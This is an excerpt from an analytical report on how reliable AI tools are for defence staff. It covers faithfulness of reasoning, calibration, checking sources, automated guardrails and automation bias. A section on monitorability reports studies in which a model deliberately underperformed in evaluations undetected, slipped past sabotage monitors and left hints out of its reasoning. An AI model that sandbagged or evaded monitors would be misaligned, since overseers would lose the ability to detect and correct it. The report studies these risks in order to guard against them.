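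The evidence supports the claim that web search usually makes answers about public facts more accurate. It doesn't support CDAO's claim that search does so "dramatically", or its promise that outputs are reliable. Google Search also can't find a rule that exists only in an internal directive. The department could find out how much search helps with its own work by putting a few hundred real staff questions to Gemini with search on and off, and having specialists mark the answers without knowing which were which.

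### Whether visible reasoning shows what drove the answer

Researchers call a model's visible reasoning faithful when its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. They can't easily inspect that process, so they usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. When a model switched to the hinted option, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of the same problem, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In defence, an analyst could supply the hint by typing "This looks like a missile part, what is it?" The model may then agree because of her suggestion while its reasoning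 discusses only the part's dimensions.

*Lie to Me* also used a keyword search to compare how often the reasoning and the answer that followed it acknowledged hints. The reasoning did so about 87.5% of the time, and the answer about 28.6%. The keyword search is rough, because it can count a passing mention as an acknowledgement, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a user who sees only the answer misses most of what the reasoning would have revealed.

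Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether port A is farther away than port B and when asked whether port B is farther away than port A. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely.

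Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect bad behaviour by reading its reasoning. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety card as calling the decrease "substantial". OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks.

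These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide its behaviour. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Deliberate evasion is a remote concern when a clerk asks about leave rules, but it matters more for an agent whose owner relies on reading its reasoning to catch misconduct. Reading the reasoning can become a less reliable check even as the answers improve, so the tests the owner repeats at each update should include the one with planted hints.

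### How far to trust a stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A warning based on the model's own confidence would therefore tend to fail on hard questions, where a user needs it most.

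Calibration also varies with the size of the model and the form of the question. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models became much better calibrated when they were given several possible answers, while smaller ones had difficulty producing meaningful confidence estimates. A vendor's calibration result from a multiple-choice test may therefore not apply when an analyst asks an open-ended question.

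Software can sometimes read a more useful signal of confidence from inside the model. For a multiple-choice question, it reads the probability that the model assigns to each option. For a short answer, it can prompt the model to judge whether its answer is true, then read the probabilities of "true" and "false". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both methods with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. If they picked one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the correct one had the higher internal probability about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also cite research in which internal probabilities were more accurate than the confidence a model stated in words. A buyer should therefore ask whether a product displays internal probabilities or stated confidence, and whether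 the vendor has checked that measure against real outcomes.

### What readers do with explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources on 308 American adults recruited through Prolific, an online panel. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no style questions with help from an imaginary AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each reply came with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. The team registered its plan in advance.

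| What accompanied Theta's answer | Participants who accepted a correct answer | Participants who accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants readily accepted wrong answers even without explanations or sources, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations alone made them accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Sources alone led them to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers almost to the level seen with neither.

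Explanations may still be worth including in some tools. If a tool gives 1,000 answers and 95% are correct, adding explanations to sources would, at the rates in the table, lead users to accept about 62 more correct answers and about 4 more wrong ones. That could be worthwhile for travel claims but not for reports that might justify a boarding. In real work, a user who rejects an answer can also look it up instead of choosing the opposite, which makes rejecting a correct answer less harmful than it was in the experiment.

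Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who clicks. Even the participants who opened a source got almost two-thirds of these answers wrong, and their sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, which is better than many tools provide. Sources also made participants more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

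Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Contradictions make readers less likely to accept a wrong answer, but most readers still miss or ignore them.

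Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 American adults, recruited through Prolific, to each judge how likely a model's answers to 40 questions were to be correct. When participants saw the model's normal explanations, they were more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one only about 59% to 60% of the time. The model's internal probabilities separated correct from wrong answers far better, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were weak. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

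Reading "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence, and reading "I am sure" raised it. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. With these responses, participants judged the model's accuracy better, but their own answers did not improve because they lacked the knowledge to do better. When they replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning is therefore most useful if it comes with another source to consult, such as the original document or a specialist.

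Neither team recruited military or intelligence staff. Trained analysts may be more used to questioning sources, and they know more about their subjects than the public knows about Brazil's population. But they would have less reason to check a tool that is right far more often than Theta, and less time to check it under a deadline. People may also check more when they are being watched. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher, the source-clicking rate was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. A demonstration with a supervisor in the room could therefore make users look far more careful than they normally are.

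### Counting the steps to notice a mismatch

The contracting officer's repair shows what "double-check everything" involves. In this invented case, the tool's answer is "You may approve the $9,000 repair yourself, because the limit without bids is $15,000", with a link to the regulation. The cited passage reads, "Officers may approve purchases of up to $15,000 without inviting bids, except that the limit for services is $2,500." A repair is a service, so the answer is wrong, even though the link works, the regulation is current, and the passage is on the right topic and contains the $15,000 figure.

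To notice the error, the officer has to complete six steps:

1. She decides that this claim needs checking.
2. She opens the link.
3. She finds the passage in a long document.
4. She reads past the $15,000 to the exception.
5. She recognises that a repair counts as a service.
6. She trusts the regulation over the tool's answer.

Kim and colleagues' participants got through the first two steps about 26% of the time. If the officer did the same and then completed each of the other four steps nine times in ten, she would catch this error about 17% of the time. The nine in ten is an assumption, and a real officer might do better or worse. On these figures, she would most often fail at the first two steps, before her expertise could help.

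A tool can remove the second and third steps by displaying the cited passage beside the claim. Even if she read the passage only half the time, she would catch the error about 36% of the time on the same assumptions. The display has to include the whole sentence, and preferably the paragraph, because an excerpt that stopped at "without inviting bids" would appear to confirm the mistake. The display should also show the rule's date.

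Answers with more citations take longer to check. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions to four search engines that write answers and found that Gemini cited about 7 sources per response on average and ChatGPT nearly 15. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who opened sources spent about a minute longer on a question than those who didn't. At one minute per source, checking a typical ChatGPT response would take about 15 minutes. *DeepResearch Bench* found that reports from an early version of Gemini's deep research agent averaged 111 citations that supported their claims. Opening all of them would take almost two hours at the same rate. A unit that wants staff to check answers should tell them which claims to check, starting with any that would change a decision.

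### Help for the reader or a record for the reviewer

An explanation can prevent the first harm only if the user sees it before acting. A cited passage may stop an officer who is about to sign. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points, a worthwhile gain for something so easy to display. But the benefit depends on a busy user, who usually doesn't click on the sources and may become more confident simply because they are there.

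Reviewing an answer after a mistake is easier because the investigator has time to read every passage, can ask a specialist, and already knows that something went wrong. LASR argues that AI decisions in defence must be accountable and reviewable, which requires someone to preserve evidence at the time. Public accounts of the false cargo report don't establish which tool the analyst used. Review can also prevent later harm. If someone checks 50 answers a week and finds that the tool keeps missing exceptions in tables of spending limits, the owner can fix the problem before the next officer relies on the tool.

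The links in an answer are a poor record of where it came from. In Amani and colleagues' data for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were based on pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. In users' own conversations, ChatGPT cited about 13% of the pages its searches returned, and Grok cited less than 2%. A reviewer who had only the finished answer could spend hours looking for a source that the system had retrieved but not cited.

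A useful log includes the question, the model's version, the searches it ran, every passage it retrieved and the answer as the user first saw it. It should hold copies of web pages as well as links, because pages change or disappear. It should also include the model's visible reasoning where the vendor makes it available, since the reasoning may show influences that the answer omits. Investigators should treat the reasoning as a lead to check against the retrieved passages, because it can leave out what mattered most. Asking the model afterwards why it gave an answer is much less useful. ChatGPT supplied reasons on request for all 12 wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study.

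The log also creates a security problem because it gathers staff's questions and extracts from restricted files in one place. LASR describes a similar difficulty in explaining an AI system's reasoning and data without exposing secrets to adversaries. The owner should protect the log at least as strongly as the most sensitive file the tool can read, and limit who may search it.

Showing the officer the whole log would probably make matters worse, because longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their judgement. She needs to see the passage that governs her purchase, the date of that passage, and a clear notice when the tool has found no source for a claim.

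## Automated checks on the answer before use

Most people who get a source link don't open it, so an error that the cited passage would reveal can still end up in a signed memo. Software can check every answer before the officer sees it by applying fixed rules, comparing each claim with the retrieved passages, asking the model the same question several times, or passing the answer to a second model. These methods detect different errors, but most of them miss false statements copied accurately from a source and mistakes that the model makes every time.

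### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a test that ordinary software applies the same way to every answer. Some rules set the format, such as requiring every answer to cite a page that the search returned. Others forbid content, such as Social Security numbers or any codeword on a list. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's websites, has its chatbot write answers in a fixed structure. The agency's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that this and other changes together made the chatbot cite its sources and avoid invented links.

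Checking the contracting tool's answers against the register of regulations in force catches invented regulation numbers. It also catches cancelled regulations, because the register is separate from the documents the model read. It won't catch the answer that wrongly let the officer approve a $9,000 repair, because that answer cited a real, current regulation and misapplied it. Codeword rules miss a secret described in other words, a weakness they share with the keyword filters on users' requests.

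### Comparing each claim with the passages

Misread sources call for a check on meaning, which usually has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. "It covers repairs too" becomes "The $15,000 limit covers repairs."
2. Software collects the passages that the tool retrieved.
3. A checking model decides whether the passages support each claim.
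4. Software withholds the answer, removes the unsupported claim or marks it for the reader.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports results for one such checker, which judges whole answers instead of single claims. Its developers trained it on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked unsupported content, and tested it on 2,700 further answers. In the best of five training runs, it caught 740 of the 943 bad answers and wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 clean ones. These counts give a miss rate of about 22% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

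More than a third of those test answers were bad. If a defence tool gave 1,000 answers a day and only 50 were bad, a checker with the same error rates would stop 39 of the bad answers and let 11 through, but it would also flag 95 good ones. Stopping 39 bad answers is a large benefit, but about seven in ten flags would be false, so marking the doubtful claim may work better than withholding the answer.

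Other checkers score in a similar range, with wide variation between subjects. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a checker catches and the share of supported claims it passes. Guessing would score 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that MiniCheck-7B, a small model built for this job, averaged 77.4% across 11 sets of claims, with results from 59.2% on ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions, to 88.0% on another set. *DecomposeRL* (2026) reports 86.3% for a small trained model and 86.8% for a frontier model, averaged over nine sets similar to the small model's training data. The two papers used different collections of tests, so the higher figures don't show that checkers improved by nine points in a year.

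Tests with artificial errors make checkers look better than they are. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses F1, a score out of 1 that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught. All five detectors it tested scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, a set of artificial errors, and one reached 0.996. None reached 0.7 on errors that arose naturally in retrieval systems. The RAGTruth checker's counts give an F1 of about 0.80, so scores above 0.7 are possible, but a vendor who quotes a score near 1 has probably used an easy test.

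F1 also fell by between 0.09 and 0.23 when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters, which is only two or three pages. A tool can give the checker shorter passages, but a cut in the wrong place could remove the services exception that made the officer's answer wrong.

Most support checks don't detect what an answer leaves out. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, doesn't count an omission as unfaithful, because leaving something out adds no unsupported claims. By that standard, the answer "The limit without bids is $15,000" would probably pass, even though the source sentence also sets a lower limit for services. The Government Digital Service therefore scores completeness separately when it tests its chatbot.

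### Why a false source passes

A claim checker checks whether the passage supports the claim, and its instructions often limit it to that passage. The prompt printed in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) instructs the checking model to judge only against the source document and adds, "Do not use outside knowledge". This instruction can prevent the checker from approving a familiar claim that the document doesn't contain, but it also leads the checker to approve a spending limit copied from a cancelled regulation, or a false shipping notice that the tool summarised accurately.

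Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, try to estimate whether a claim is true instead of only whether the passages support it. They split the probability into two parts:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

For the unsupported part in long answers, the software removes the passages and measures the probability the model assigns to the claim from its training alone, so a true statement that the passages omit can pass. For the supported part, the software uses the model's confidence with the passages in place, which can reveal that the model took the wrong name or number from a sound document.

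The method detected factual errors better than the alternatives Fadeeva and colleagues tried, but it offers little protection against a false document. They note that models become more confident in a statement when it appears in the retrieved text, whether or not it is true. The cancelled limit would probably score high on both support and confidence.

Detecting a false source requires evidence from another source. A regulation can be checked against the official register, but for a claim in a foreign newspaper the software has to search for independent evidence and weigh it, which is much harder. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checker built on a small open model with 293 claims. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when small stores of relevant evidence were replaced with full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia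 passages. Letting the model plan further searches did not recover the loss. On ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about climate, the best system in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) was right only 45% of the time.

An automated fact-checker can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' test was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model reasoned that the claim was false but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, a fixed rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

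With the small stores, the system reported that there was too little evidence to judge 34 claims that had a definite answer, though the model had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. The model gave no definite verdict on 15 of those 33, and fixed rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. On one of the three sets of claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%. A team that adds fixed rules after a checking model should log the verdict before and after the rules act, so it can tell whether to repair the model or the rules.

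### Asking the same question several times

Consistency methods check an answer without a source by asking the model the same question several times. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, its answers should agree if it has a firm basis for them and vary if it is guessing.

The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues brought to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. The software puts the same question to the model perhaps ten times, then groups the answers by meaning. "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" belong together, in an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025). It then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

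Semantic entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

Here p is the share of the probability in each group, and the formula sums over all groups. In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten attempts give $15,000 as the limit, the entropy is 0. If seven give $15,000 and three give $2,500, it is about 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3. The owner picks a threshold above which the tool warns the user or declines to answer. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating one.

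*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only confabulations, a subset of hallucinations in which the wrong answer is arbitrary and tends to change from one attempt to the next. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of detector on self-consistent errors, using four open models and a set of science and trivia questions. An error counted as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning.

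The detectors' score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range of AUROC scores over eight tests.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors made every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| The model judges whether its own answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
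| A classifier trained on the model's internal signals | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus signals from a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy works well on errors that vary, but on errors that repeat it is no better than guessing. It did worse than guessing in most of the tests because a model that always gives the same wrong answer looks more certain than one that words a correct answer in different ways. In the larger models that Tan and colleagues tested, errors that vary were much rarer, while errors that repeat were about as common or slightly more common. If that pattern continues in today's much larger models, which they did not test, consistency checks will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

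How well hallucinations can be detected by comparing repeated answers depends on the questions. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave identical answers in all ten attempts for about 12% of its hallucinations, so most were potentially detectable. But on the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, scored only 0.595. BEACON's own method, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, reached 0.825 in its best run.

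Retrieval makes the weakness worse. If the search returns the cancelled regulation every time, all ten attempts will probably repeat its limit, and the entropy will be zero. Running a new search for each attempt gives some protection if the searches return different documents, but not if the cancelled regulation always ranks first.

Long answers raise another difficulty because a model writes each sentence as a continuation of the ones before it. After inventing an exercise, it may confidently supply the dates and the units that took part. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with those that directly followed it. In four small models, the later claims were nearly four times as numerous, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. The work is a single-author preprint and needs confirmation on larger models, but it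 gives a reason to check the claims in a long report separately and to recheck everything that depends on a claim the software has flagged.

### A second model as judge

A model judge checks the finished answer against a standard the owner has written and returns a verdict. The standard may cover whether the sources support the answer, whether it is correct, its tone, or which subjects are forbidden. A judge can enforce rules that no pattern could express, such as "do not give legal advice".

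The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers the public's questions from official guidance, and its developers published their reasons for adding such a judge. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), their design record, testers who attacked an early version exposed problems that the team didn't believe it could fix by rewording the model's instructions. The team considered three designs:

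- A separate model call for each rule would show clearly which rule an answer had broken, but it would be slower and cost more.
- A single call that covered all the rules would be faster and cheaper, but less transparent, and the long prompt might cause mistakes.
- A model trained specially for the job could be more accurate, but it would need many examples and retraining.

The team chose a single call to GPT-4o, partly to be ready in time for a live pilot. The team's tests showed good accuracy at lower cost, although the record does not include error rates. The team also decided not to train a specialised model, and acknowledged that it would therefore have no evidence of how one compared with GPT-4o.

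The team worried most about false alarms, because blocking good answers would make the service less useful. Because the pilot was closed, it accepted that some inappropriate answers would get through. That reasoning depends on the number of users. A later trial allowed up to 2,000 people, and in May 2026 the Government Digital Service announced that it was opening the chatbot to all GOV.UK app users. A defence team that accepts misses during a pilot should set a new limit on them before it expands access.

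By April 2026 the judge was returning the numbers of the rules an answer had broken, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, which recovers some of the transparency lost by using a single call. The page lists personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of forbidden content, but not factual errors. The Government Digital Service tests accuracy separately, with model judges and human experts. It measures accuracy against GOV.UK's own pages, so an answer that repeats an outdated page could pass both checks.

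The choice of model to check the answers also matters. The Government Digital Service's October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, states that "another" language model checks each answer, but the only one it lists is Claude Sonnet 4, so the same model probably wrote and checked the answers at that time. This is reasonable for spotting a phone number or a political opinion, but it is a poor way to find factual mistakes, because a judge that makes the same mistake will approve the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same provider.

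A different model can help check the answer. Tan and colleagues found that on questions where Qwen2.5-14B made an error every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They also trained a classifier on a second model's internal signals as it processed the answer. In one test, this classifier scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 when using signals from the model that wrote the answer. If a commercial model's internal signals are hidden, a buyer could use this approach by running an open model alongside it.

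Approvals from several judge models are weaker evidence than the same number of independent confirmations, even when the models come from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers estimated that the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing between answers is a different task from checking a fact, so these numbers may not carry over.

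Claims that a judge model rejects also need checking. Fadeeva and colleagues used GPT-4o with web search to label claims. Its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" or "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time, so people reviewed all of the latter.

### What no guardrail can guarantee

All these methods make errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), an early preprint dated November, proves that for some policies better engineering can't remove them all. For a language model that can produce any finite piece of text, a program that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for any output, whether it breaks the policy.

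If an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden, the owner can use it as a perfect guardrail. Conversely, a perfect guardrail would itself provide such an algorithm, since anyone could check a piece of text by seeing whether the guardrail blocked it. Where no such algorithm exists, every guardrail misclassifies infinitely many possible outputs. One that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

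Software can exactly enforce a policy such as "no answer may contain a codeword on this list" by searching the text. A commander would probably prefer "block every false statement and pass every true one", but that policy covers statements of arithmetic, and Kurt Gödel's 1931 work implies that no algorithm can separate all the true ones from all the false ones. This result doesn't apply to a tool that discusses only spending limits. A checker would miss a false report about a ship's cargo because the software has no information about what is on board, which is a separate problem from the one Gödel's work describes.

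The same limit applies to code. No program can read every possible script and decide correctly whether it would ever delete a personnel record. But software that monitors the script as it runs can enforce a ban on these deletions exactly, by stopping each one just before it happens, if it can detect and block every action the script takes. This is another reason to control an agent's actions when it uses a tool instead of trying to judge its text in advance.

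The theorem barely constrains error rates in practice. Real tools limit the length of their answers, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guardrail exists in principle, although no general method can construct one for every policy. The theorem also covers all possible outputs, most of which nobody will ever see, so a guardrail could be wrong about infinitely many strange texts and still make very few mistakes on a contracting office's questions.

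A low average error rate doesn't protect against an attacker who looks for the errors. According to Amer and colleagues, the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that come from an attacker, times the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output through, times the harm that output does. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, a forbidden output gets through at least once in 2,000 uses on average, however accurate the guardrail is for other users.

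They recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect state the error rate it tolerates, the kind of use it covers and the attacker it assumes. For the contracting tool, "the system must never give false information" could become "on questions drawn from officers' real work, no more than 1 in 200 answers that reach the user may misstate a spending limit, and the checks may block no more than 1 correct answer in 50". These error rates are examples. The owner would set separate ones for planted documents, whose text an attacker chooses.

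## User training and human review

Errors that the automated checks miss reach the user. The user may have had some training in using the tool, and a supervisor may review the result before anyone acts on it. Organisations rely on training and review as guardrails, but people who have learned about AI still accept a good deal of wrong advice.

### What training is meant to change

Training should change what users ask, what they enter, whether they check the answers and when they stop using the tool. A well-trained contracting officer asks the regulation finder which rule covers a repair, but not whether a supplier is honest. She leaves the supplier's bank details out of her question and reads the cited passage before she signs. If the tool gives two different spending limits for the same purchase, she closes it and phones the legal office.

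Rules about what to ask and enter are easy to teach, and software can support them with access controls and filters. The tool's owner can also check whether the training worked by comparing the number of blocked entries before and after the course. Checking answers and knowing when to stop are harder to teach because a busy officer has to notice a fault in an answer that looks right. The effect of this training is also harder to measure because no log records the faults she misses.

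### The training that GenAI.mil users get

When GenAI.mil opened, the Pentagon promised free training to all department employees. Federal Times reported that the sessions were meant to build employees' confidence in AI tools and teach them to use the tools to their full potential. In July 2026, Major Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, called training the key to wider adoption, according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. He wanted staff to feel comfortable with the technology and leaders to show them how to use it in their jobs. The department has also mandated use of the platform and set up a task force that places technical experts in operational units (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

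These accounts don't include a syllabus, a test or the number of people who have completed a course. The published user numbers don't show how many people have been trained, because a person can use the platform for months without taking any training.

The stated aims also differ from what the department's own advisers had recommended. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in August 2023 to study generative AI, concluded that users must understand a system's capabilities and limitations before deploying it in safety-critical or security-critical work. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* recommended plain-language guidance on both. Clark said some Marines "just jump in and use it" while others are very hesitant. A course that builds confidence suits the hesitant ones, but the others need to see the tool make mistakes. If the department judges a course by how much people use the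 tool afterwards, it will count more use by either group as success. A commander can tell which kind of course a unit took by checking whether any of the exercises contains a false answer.

### A little knowledge of AI and more reliance on it

Over-reliance on automation has killed people in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The error began in an automated aid, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse.

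In a 2024 study in *International Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

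Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining familiarity, experience and a short quiz. After AI advice, people with the least background switched their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% among those with the most. For familiarity alone, which meant hearing or reading about AI, the rate rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

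If knowing a little about AI causes people to rely on it more, a short introductory course could make a cautious novice more dependent on the tool. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign participants to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. They also counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so their measure includes switches to right answers, which the aid is meant to produce.

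The data are also thin at the upper end, since only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, and it isn't clear at what score reliance peaks. The average rates peak at about 0.2, near the middle of the sample, but the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. A training officer therefore can't tell from this experiment how much teaching would take someone past the point of greatest reliance.

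### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in the same experiment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

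| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched when told that the adviser was thoroughly tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when told that the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

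The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also paid attention to what the researchers told them about testing, which the public almost ignored. That is encouraging if the claim of testing is true, but if an announcement exaggerates a tool's reliability, the same attentiveness would lead cadets to trust the tool too much.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Their figures give little support to the AI part of that explanation. In their statistical comparison of the two groups, neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score predicted whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the AI scale, which would put them near the peak of the earlier fitted curve, yet they relied less on wrong advice. Selection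 for the academy, military training in general, or the three years between the surveys could each account for part of the gap.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, almost the same as the public's 45.1%, and describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The cadets' figure is probably too high. It is based on 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

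Distrust of a tool's output can also be deadly. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. A course that teaches only suspicion could therefore cause harm.

The cadets' task was much simpler than checking a language model's report. In the easier rounds, they could compare the picture with a guide and see the right answer in seconds, whereas an analyst may need an hour and a second document. The experiment also left out errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a summary leaves out a warning and the reader never looks for it. The advice was also often wrong, which gave the cadets reason to be careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation-bias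 errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users of a more reliable tool may therefore need stronger reminders to check it.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

Doctors are a useful comparison for analysts because both judge uncertain cases from written evidence in a field they know well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the output critically.

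Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual references. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three doctors who didn't know which group was which then marked the reasoning.

Doctors who received clean recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the clean group and 76.1% in the flawed group. Only half the flawed group's cases contained errors, so the planted errors may have lowered scores by about 28 points on each affected case, assuming they didn't influence the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about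 70% of participants consulted the model, although doing so was optional.

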